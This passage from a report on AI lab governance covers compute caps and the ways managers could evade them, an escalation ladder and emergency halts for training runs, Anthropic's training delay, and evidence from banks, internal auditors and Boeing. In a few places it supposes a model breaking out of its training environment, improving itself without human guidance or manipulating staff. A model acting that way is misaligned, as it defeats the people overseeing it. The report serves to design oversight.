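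The hardest choice may be how often to audit. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases could go by between yearly audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half of that gap, so auditors can't examine every release closely without slowing the lab considerably. They could more realistically check once a year whether the rules for releases work, and save rapid reviews for incidents and unexpected results.

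### What the law expects of directors who hear a warning

A direct line also changes the directors' legal position. Delaware law governs the boards of many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no real attempt to set up a monitoring system, or by ignoring the warnings it produces.

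The best-known recent test of the first kind of breach is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from Blue Bell's outbreak. A lower court had dismissed a shareholder's claim against the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The court left boards wide discretion over how to monitor their business, but held that they must at least try to put a reasonable board-level monitoring system in place. Following food safety regulations was not enough, because nominal compliance did not imply that the board itself was monitoring safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

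This makes it risky for directors to avoid a direct line in order to stay uninformed. If they have no way to hear about a danger central to the business, that gap may itself support a claim. Once they have a line, the risk leader's warning leaves a record. The Blue Bell shareholder built the case by using a legal right to inspect company records, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. In a similar case against a lab, it would look very bad if the risk leader had sent a written warning and the minutes that followed never mentioned it.

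In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Delaware's Court of Chancery let both kinds of claim proceed after two 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

Directors are still hard to hold liable. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags, as Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains. Jones Day saw no "sea change" in *Marchand*, and Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls the standards high but "not insurmountable". The *Marchand* ruling also came at an early stage of the case, when judges assume that the shareholder's factual claims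 are true.

The duty gives directors a strong reason to discuss a warning, but a much weaker one to follow it. If Larkfield's directors read a warning, question the risk leader and the head of research, and approve the release for reasons they write down, a court would probably not find bad faith, even if the model later caused a disaster. Blue Bell's failure also concerned food safety law. If a lab exceeds a threshold it set for itself, judges may treat that decision as an ordinary business risk.

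### Should safety staff work beside the people they check?

Some people would instead move safety staff into the teams that build the models, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment researchers. An evaluator who works beside researchers may hear about a risky training method months before there is a model to test, and can suggest a safer one. A separate unit may not see the model until it is hard to change.

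Separation can also leave evaluators with less expertise. Schuett reports that critics of the three lines model say risk staff often lack the skills to challenge the people who run the business. He also thinks some labs already have a divide between product and safety teams, which makes trust harder to build. Even the IIA, which cares a great deal about independence, says regular informal contact makes employees more candid with auditors.

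But this kind of influence depends on goodwill, and asking for a delay uses up a lot of it. An evaluator may win many small arguments about training data and still lose the one about the release date. If the head of research also sets the evaluator's pay, the evaluator has a good reason not to ask for a delay.

One answer is to split the functional and administrative reporting lines. Larkfield's evaluators could keep their desks in the research division, where a research manager would handle their equipment and holidays, while the risk leader would assign their tests, receive their findings and decide their pay. This would preserve most of the benefits of working together but remove the head of research's strongest means of influencing them. Evaluators would still want to please friendly colleagues, and the hidden favours that Tirole described would still be possible. The IIA suggests rotating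 auditors between business units to balance close contact against objectivity, but evaluators who move too often will lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

A lab can also divide safety work between teams. Schuett mentions that a separate team may test a model before release, using prompts the developers have not seen. People who help build safeguards can reasonably report to the head of research, because they mostly want the same thing, but those who judge whether the finished model is safe enough need their own reporting line, because they will have their most important findings when the head of research least wants to hear them.

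## How does a recommendation such as a compute cap become a binding decision?

Larkfield's risk leader can now tell the board that the head of research has refused a compute cap, but the company still has no procedure for settling the dispute. The company also needs to define what a cap limits, because managers can comply with a vague cap while changing little.

### Four kinds of compute cap

The simplest compute cap sets a maximum number of operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that chips may perform in one training run. More operations generally make a model more capable, so the cap limits how far a new model can get ahead of those that evaluators have already tested. A 2023 US executive order, reversed in January 2025, set a reporting threshold instead, requiring companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Hastings-Woodhouse,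 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

The easiest way around this cap is to split the run. Larkfield's researchers could stop at the limit, save the model, and resume training under another project name. They could also have a large model write the training data for a small one and count only the small one's operations. To prevent this, the cap has to cover all the computing used to make a model, including earlier runs and the generation of its training data.

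Better training methods are harder to account for in a compute cap because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. Labs therefore also use "effective compute", which adjusts for such improvements. This adjustment requires an estimate of how much a new method helped, and the people best able to make it usually work on the project.

A cap on training also doesn't limit the computing a model uses afterwards. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to growing evidence that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains and that companies were turning to inference, the computing a model does to produce an answer. Larkfield could obey a cap on training and then let the finished model run ten times as long on each answer.

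A lab can also limit how fast a project trains its model by capping the project's share of the cluster, the pool of linked chips used for training. If a project gets a fifth of Larkfield's 50,000 chips, training takes at least five times as long as it would on the whole cluster, which gives evaluators more time to test the model while it trains. But the project can still use any total amount of compute if it waits long enough, and the same share amounts to more chips whenever the lab expands the cluster. The team might also rent chips from a cloud company or borrow another team's. OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team was a minimum rather than a cap, but the argument over it shows that a percentage means little unless the rule defines what it is a percentage of and when it applies.

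A third kind of cap limits the AI agents that write code and run experiments for the next model. The lab can restrict how many work at once or how much computing power they use. The cap is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. A researcher can get around it by relabelling capability work as safety work, since an experiment on making training more reliable may serve both. Agents can also start other agents, so the lab has to count those too.

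A lab can limit the rate of scaling, for example by forbidding any model with more than twice the effective compute of the last one it fully tested. This gives evaluators a chance to see a dangerous ability in a weaker form. Without a minimum interval between steps, however, the lab could double effective compute three times in quick succession, an eightfold increase.

Some labs have used similar steps to decide when to test. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework set tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. Each round gives a risk team an occasion to recommend that the lab stop increasing compute, but the testing rules don't themselves stop the growth.

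According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a law could either cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable or block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and he prefers the second. A company can't get round a capability threshold by splitting a run. But the threshold works only if tests can show that a model has crossed it, while a compute cap can stop a run that nobody has tested properly.

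### The escalation ladder

Suppose Larkfield plans a training run of 6×10²⁶ operations. Just before the halfway point, evaluators test a saved copy of the model and find it much better at breaking into computer networks than they expected. A fault in the test software spoiled some of the attempts, so they can't be sure of the result. The risk leader asks for a cap of 3×10²⁶ operations until the evaluators have repeated the test, which will take ten days.

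An escalation ladder is a fixed series of people who must each decide by a deadline. Larkfield's might look like this, with deadlines counted from the day the risk leader sends the recommendation.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The run reaches a point at which the rules require a test, and the risk team assesses the result | Before day 0 |
| Written recommendation | The risk leader sets out the cap, the evidence for it, and what would lift it | Day 0 |
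| Manager's answer | The head of research accepts or refuses in writing; silence counts as refusal | Day 2 |
| Chief executive | A refusal goes up automatically; the chief executive imposes the cap or backs the refusal | Day 4 |
| Risk committee | If the chief executive backs the refusal, the three outside directors hear both sides and decide | Day 7 |
| Full board | The chief executive or the risk leader can appeal, and the board's decision is final | Day 10 |

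Fixed rules should trigger reports, so that reporting doesn't depend on whether someone is willing to speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. She would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for stopping, so that leaders hear about a danger before it becomes intolerable.

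The written recommendation has to include the condition for lifting the cap. If the condition is that Larkfield wait "until the risk team is satisfied", the head of research can fairly complain that the wait may never end. Both sides can check a condition such as "until the evaluators have run the corrected test on 20 attempts".

A written refusal puts the head of research's disagreement on record, so the recommendation isn't just quietly worked around. The head of research has to say whether the finding is wrong, the risk is tolerable or a different safeguard would be enough. The refusal should also go to the chief executive automatically. Otherwise the risk leader has to decide each time whether to go over a colleague's head, and may hold back in case a more serious dispute comes up later.

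The risk committee has three days to judge a technical argument, and its members may not be able to. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that could help. When an employee formally disagrees about safety, a panel of three, ideally experts from outside that employee's chain of command, reviews the case, and the employee can appeal. In her version, a representative could also argue the case for someone who wants to stay anonymous. Larkfield could keep such a panel on call to advise its directors.

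Whether a cap survives an appeal can depend on whether the chief executive votes. Three of Larkfield's seven directors sit on the risk committee, and the chief executive is one of the other four. If the chief executive votes, the four directors outside the committee can lift a cap that the committee imposed unanimously. If the chief executive has to abstain, the remaining three can only tie with the committee. Larkfield then needs a rule for ties, and the safer one is that the cap stays unless a majority votes to lift it.

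Ten days is too long if a model seems to be breaking out of its training environment. In such an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run at once by telling one designated person, who would carry out the order. The employee would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

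Somebody who wants to sabotage the project could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore mentions a weaker version in which employees can only request a halt, and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. That may be too slow if a dangerous model can do its damage within an hour, and experts disagree about how likely this is. A halted run can resume from its last saved copy, so letting employees halt a run themselves seems worth the occasional false alarm if the halt is short.

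### Does the run continue while they argue?

The ladder specifies who decides and by when, but not what the chips do while the decision is pending. Suppose each of Larkfield's 50,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they would perform about 4.3×10²⁴ a day, so the whole run would take about 139 days and the second half about 69.

If the rule is "continue until someone decides", the run will be 14% over the proposed cap when the full board meets on day 10, which may not matter much. But if the escalation ladder has no deadlines and the board next meets in ten weeks, the head of research will get the full 6×10²⁶ operations without having to persuade anyone, because the run will have finished before the directors discuss whether to stop it halfway.

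Under a "stop until someone decides" rule, as with a right to suspend a release, the head of research has to hurry, while the evaluators can use the same ten days to repeat the test. If the model does badly on the corrected version, the dispute may end before it reaches the full board.

But this gives the risk leader a lot of power. A team that can stop a run for ten days by sending a memo may do so too readily, and managers will pressure it not to put its concerns in memos. Larkfield could let the risk leader stop each run once alone and require the committee's agreement after that. It could also let disputed runs continue for a fixed number of extra operations, though this makes little sense if the fear is that someone could steal the model or that it could do harm during training.

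Hastings-Woodhouse favours stopping first, with increasingly senior people having to approve a pause the longer it lasts. She also wants technical teams to present the board with a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that continuing is safe, before they resume. These rules can conflict. If the board neither extends the pause nor accepts a safety case, the first rule suggests that the run should resume and the second that it should stay stopped. A lab that copied the scheme would have to specify which rule takes priority, or whoever controls the chips would decide.

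### Who controls the chips?

Labs use scheduling software to decide which jobs run on which chips. If the head of research's staff administer that software, the head of research can refuse a cap by not having it entered, or have a limit raised for one night and lowered in the morning. For a cap to be binding, someone outside the project must therefore control the compute quota, which is the amount of computing the software lets each project use.

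At Larkfield, an infrastructure team could enforce the cap, under an executive whose bonus doesn't depend on the release. The software would save the model and stop the job at 3×10²⁶ operations, and two people from different departments would have to approve any increase. The emergency route also needs someone similarly independent to carry out pause orders. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate that job among senior staff and keep whoever holds it away from the model, in case the model has become good at manipulating people.

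The same team should keep the usage logs and give the risk team a copy that nobody can alter. For anyone to catch a training run split into several jobs, the logs have to record which saved model each job started from, how many chips it used and for how long. Enforcing a limit on AI agents also requires a record of which model the agents used and what the work was for.

The risk team can check the logs against the size of the cluster. Larkfield's 50,000 chips provide 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs, idle time and repairs add up to only 1.1 million, somebody has to explain the missing 100,000, which is enough to run more than 4,000 chips all day. This check won't find chips rented elsewhere, so the finance department should also send the risk team the lab's cloud bills.

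### What a ten-day wait costs

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the wait costs Larkfield

50,000 chips × 24 hours × 10 days × $2 = $24 million

if the chips stand idle, and less if other projects can use them. By the same arithmetic the whole run costs about $333 million, so the wait adds at most 7%.

Now suppose the risk leader fears that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The wait is worth its cost if it reduces the probability of that attack by more than

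$24 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.00024,

or 0.024 percentage points. That is about 1 chance in 4,200. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the repeated test confirms a real danger, and that danger would lead to the attack 1 time in 200 unless Larkfield fixed it, then waiting cuts the probability by 0.025 points. That is just enough.

Larkfield would not pay for all of that damage, however, because a company can't lose more than it has and many victims could never prove in court where the attacker got help. If Larkfield expects to pay only $1 billion, the wait has to cut the probability of the attack by 2.4 percentage points to pay for itself, which is 100 times the earlier figure. If the chance of confirming a danger is still 1 in 20, that danger would have to lead to the attack almost half the time to justify the wait.

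A head of research who considers only the company's money can therefore refuse the cap without being careless or dishonest, even when the wait is clearly worthwhile for everyone else. A bonus tied to the release date makes refusal even more attractive. Larkfield can change the outcome by making managers responsible for more of the harm or by giving the decision to someone else.

Taking the cap to the board helps only if the directors count losses that management leaves out. If they also count just the $1 billion, they will refuse the cap for the same reason. Directors should therefore agree in advance whose losses they will count. Some have a legal basis for counting losses to people outside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose board must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI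 Trust Fire The CEO?*. That duty doesn't fix how much weight each side gets. If Larkfield's directors counted $10 billion of the damage, a tenth of the total, the wait would have to cut the probability by 0.24 points.

This calculation leaves out what a late release might cost. If ten days' delay also lost Larkfield $200 million in profit, the required reduction would rise from 0.024 to 0.224 points for the full harm, and from 2.4 to 22.4 points for the company's share. Managers who oppose a cap will stress such losses, and directors should ask how managers estimated them. A pause halfway through training may delay the release by fewer days than the pause lasts, because staff can continue other preparations.

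Nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster to a hundredth of a percentage point, so a board shouldn't use this calculation to make the decision. Its main use is to show directors how much the answer depends on whose losses they count.

### Anthropic's waiting period and pretraining delay

Anthropic announced two limits on its own work on 30 November 2026. One was to postpone pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pretraining of its next model was delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay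 if necessary.

The other limit is a 14-day wait after Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, UA.News reports. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

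Neither step is strictly a compute cap. The delay postpones a run without limiting its size, and Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. The 14-day wait limits what the company does with a new model, but not how many agents it runs on the old one. If major models arrive about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, 14 days is about an eighth of the gap, while 60 to 90 days would be more than half.

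The delay still seems to have set the company back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News, it also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance.

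Amodei made the announcement, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes "voluntary and unilateral actions we have taken". Lotz's Axios article, the Reuters report and the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* all present the steps as the company's own, and none mentions a recommendation from a risk team, a manager who objected, or a board vote. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These accounts don't show whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it, or was only told about it.

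Anthropic had made the decision several weeks before Amodei announced it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share-listing documents of 26 October said that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". The post points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

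Both steps look quite different from what Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project.

| | Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A threshold set in advance or an employee's alarm | The company's judgement that it needed more time | The end of training for a frontier model |
| What stops | The training run | The start of pretraining | Use of the new model for capabilities research |
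| What ends it | The board's approval of a safety case | The company's satisfaction with its progress | The fourteenth day |

The 14-day wait is the clearer of Anthropic's two steps, because its start and end don't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk. Its weak point is the exemption for safety work, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone logs which jobs use the new model. An outsider with access to such logs could check fairly easily whether Anthropic had observed the wait.

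The condition for resuming is the weaker part of the pretraining delay. Anthropic has said what it wants to improve but, as Tech Trenches complains, it alone decides when it has improved enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers pause certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

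In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from the October documents that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The November steps show that it will accept at least a modest delay without waiting for its competitors, but they don't show what would happen if its risk staff asked for a delay that Amodei opposed.

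### Has a board ever imposed a compute limit on unwilling managers?

No AI lab's board is publicly known to have turned a recommended compute cap into a binding decision. In the closest recent example of staff concerns stopping a project, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU describes this as the company's decision and doesn't suggest that directors overruled anyone. OpenAI's board did fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but it didn't order a limit on computing power.

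The lack of a known case is weak evidence that boards never override management. Boards meet in private, and neither side gains much by publicising a disagreement. A chief executive who expects to lose the vote can also accept the cap beforehand and announce it as the company's own idea, so boards may have the most influence in cases that look voluntary from outside.

Nobody outside the labs has seen whether an order such as a compute cap would hold once it became expensive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The same question applies to a compute cap, and a lab could answer part of it by publishing how many caps its risk team recommended, how many of those caps managers refused, and who settled each dispute.

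## What does the evidence from banks, auditors and aircraft makers show?

No lab has published such figures, and there are too few labs to compare statistically, so the best evidence on reporting lines comes from older industries. Banks have chief risk officers, most large companies have internal auditors, and Boeing employs engineers who approve parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf. Like safety evaluators, these people sometimes have to tell their bosses that something profitable is too risky.

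### Chief risk officers in the 2007–2008 crisis

The most direct test of a reporting line to the board is Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They compared how US banks were organised in 2006 with how the banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Their sample had 372 banks, but they knew the reporting line for only 85, mostly large ones. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six.

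Aebi and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to compare banks while holding features such as size and capital constant. Over the 18 months, shares in banks where the risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than shares in similar banks with neither arrangement. Shares in banks where the risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Profits showed the same pattern.

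These results support a board line, but they depend on 13 banks, so one or two unusual cases could have changed them a lot. The effect also looks too large. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value, so an effect this size would mean a board line prevented nearly all of a typical loss. And if reporting to the chief executive just didn't help, the six banks that did so should have done about as well as the banks with neither arrangement. They did far worse, which suggests they differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they had no valid way to correct for it.

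Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors with experience of running a bank or insurer, did no better in the crisis and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers to increase shareholders' wealth by taking risks that later turned out badly. A risk officer with a direct line to such a board would be warning people who wanted those risks taken, so the board might not act on the warning.

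Having a risk committee didn't help by itself either. In the main estimate for the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each yearly meeting with returns about 5 points higher. By that estimate, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average was about four. Few of the banks had a committee, so this is only weak evidence that committees are more useful when they meet often.

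### Stronger risk departments and smaller losses

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses more data but addresses a broader question. It scores the risk management of 72 US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee meets more often than average. The score doesn't include who the risk officer reports to, so the study is evidence about the officer's status and the board's attention, not about a direct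 line to the board.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared the scores with tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. They measured it as a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. This fall averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, had about 5% lower tail risk the next year. When they followed the same banks over time, the figure was about 13%. These reductions would turn a 4.7% fall into one of about 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

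These effects are modest, and more believable than those Aebi and colleagues found. But it is hard to tell which part of the score matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, neither was clearly linked to tail risk within the same bank over time. The study therefore doesn't show which of the safer banks' practices a lab should copy first.

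### Careful banks may choose careful structures

A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also make safer loans. Its risk officer will then appear to have prevented losses that the bank would have avoided anyway. Suppose ten cautious banks each lose 20% in a crisis and ten reckless banks each lose 50%, whatever their reporting lines. If more of the cautious banks give their risk officer a line to the board, banks with that line will lose less on average, even though the line made no difference.

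| | Cautious banks | Reckless banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the board | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| No line to the board | 2 | 8 | 44% |

A researcher who couldn't tell cautious banks from reckless ones would find an 18-point advantage for banks with a direct line to the board, but that advantage would come entirely from which banks had chosen to have one.

There is some evidence that real banks differ in this way. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. The crisis doesn't seem to have changed their attitude to risk.

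Following the same bank over time removes the effect of a constant attitude to risk, but not of a change in attitude. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same month. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated how much of a bank's later score they could predict from reforms at other banks of similar size after 1998. Those reforms might influence how a bank organised itself, but shouldn't directly affect its losses years later. The link with lower risk remained. They still think that strong risk management reduces risk and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both, and they say these two effects are very hard to separate.

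Selection can also make risk officers look harmful, because a bank that plans to expand into dangerous products has a good reason to hire one first. This makes it harder to interpret a study of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010 by the sociologist Kim Pernell and two colleagues. According to a University of Toronto summary, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset), but no more likely to use safer, traditional kinds.

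In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), Pernell and her colleagues argue that risk officers helped to cause this. They say risk experts aimed to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, which led them to favour the new derivatives. Appointing a risk officer may also have made other managers feel that someone else was handling the danger. Neither problem depends much on the reporting line. A risk officer who sees the job as finding profitable risks will take that view to the board as well.

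### What happened when the law imposed the structure

A law that forces reluctant banks to change avoids much of the selection problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

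Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared banks that had to add a committee or a risk officer with large banks that already had one, to see whether risk fell more in the first group. If other parts of the law affected both groups equally, their effects would cancel out. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with those just below it.

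*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), which summarises the final version of the study, reports no sign that the law's risk oversight requirements made banks safer. The study included 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures of risk and different comparisons. The new structure was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in 83%. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce apparent reductions in about 2.5%.

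This is stronger evidence of what a legal requirement does than the earlier studies provide, but it doesn't directly test the reporting line. The 2019 version covers 94 banks. Its researchers couldn't tell from company filings whether a risk officer reported to both the chief executive and the committee, so they could record only whether the bank had a risk officer. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. The researchers found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the new committees and officers.

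*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the result. It too found no fall in risk at banks legally required to set up a committee. Banks that chose to have one had lower tail risk afterwards, but more volatile share prices overall. When members of a voluntary committee knew more about risk, the bank had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk it took. Stulz and colleagues argue that a committee is most useful at a large, complex bank, where ordinary accounts don't show the main dangers, so a simple bank may gain little from one.

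They also interviewed the chairs of risk committees, including 14 at banks. The chairs got most of their information from the chief risk officer, often by phone, and none described a chief executive who got in the way. But they estimated that their committees spent more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, and said they seldom disagreed with management about risk policy. Managers may have been sensible, or the committees may have been too easy on them, though chairs are unlikely to say that about their own committees.

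### Auditors who feared the audit committee

An experiment can show how a risk officer thinks before a report reaches the board, which the bank studies can't. It also avoids the selection problem because the researchers decide who reports to whom. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company. They varied the level of risk and whether the auditor would report to management or to the board's audit committee.

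Auditors who were to report to the audit committee felt more personally threatened by the prospect of reporting a high risk than those who were to report to management, and they rated the risk lower. The case for a direct line predicts the opposite, because the line bypasses managers who might soften the finding.

An auditor who takes a problem to a manager may be able to settle it quietly. Taking it to the committee can embarrass managers the auditor has to keep working with, and directors may ask why nobody found the problem sooner. A false alarm also does more lasting damage to the auditor's reputation if it reaches the board.

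The experiment was limited because the auditors were judging a hypothetical company and had nothing to lose. Real directors may also be more reassuring than imagined ones. Auditors who reported to management might have been overstating the risk, since higher assessments aren't always more accurate. The experiment measured only what auditors wrote, so it doesn't show how either audience would have acted on it.

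A related experiment with certified internal auditors in Australia gives a different reason to doubt that closeness to the board is enough. Unlike the 2010 experiment, it varied the strength of auditors' relationship with the audit committee rather than their reporting line. A strong relationship didn't seem to affect their willingness to report a breakdown in risk procedures to the committee, but heavy involvement in the company's risk management did. This supports keeping auditors out of work they will later have to judge.

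Even if the fear is real, a direct line can still be worth having. In the first Larkfield example, 51% of bad findings reached the board, so a direct line would make things worse only if fear of the board reduced the share that the risk leader passes on from 80% to below 51%. Fewer than 1% of the findings that would delay a release reached the board, so for those, a direct line would make things worse only if fear led the risk leader to withhold almost all of them. The result therefore matters most for companies whose managers are fairly honest, where a direct line would help less.

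What the risk leader sends the board also matters. The auditors in the experiment gave a judgement, which is easy to slant without lying. A count of successful attempts is harder to slant, so Larkfield's board could ask for the raw results along with the risk team's conclusion.

### Boeing's engineers with two masters

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. They examine designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing these engineers used to be called authorised representatives and are now called unit members.

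Boeing pays the engineers who certify its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these engineers and they dealt directly with its technical staff. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose and managed the engineers, who raised problems with Boeing's managers first. They formally worked for the FAA, but Boeing held most of the power over them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

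The committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives didn't tell the FAA things that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of them, an engineer, raised concerns within Boeing but not with the FAA, despite being able to report to both, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also discusses a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply, and perceiving pressure isn't the same as giving in to it. Still, Boeing ran the survey itself, two years before the first crash.

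Passing a warning to the regulator didn't always help either. The House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An engineer's warning could get past Boeing's management and still be overruled by FAA managers, who also wanted to keep a project moving.

Some engineers were assigned conflicting duties. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from one who tested engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". An AI evaluator who helps train a model's safeguards and then judges whether they are good enough has much the same conflict.

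In 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more say in choosing the people who do this work and more direct oversight of them, and prohibited companies from interfering. Boeing also reorganised the management of its unit members. A panel of experts then reviewed the results for the FAA, using more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

In its 2024 report, the panel said Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. The panel also said that Boeing urged employees to "Seek, Speak & Listen" but gave little or no attention to seeking and listening.

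Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, said in remarks published by her office (2024) that interference was still happening. The reforms therefore seem to have helped without solving the problem. How much they helped is unknown because no study compares the number of suppressed warnings before and after.

### Bank examiners who work inside the bank

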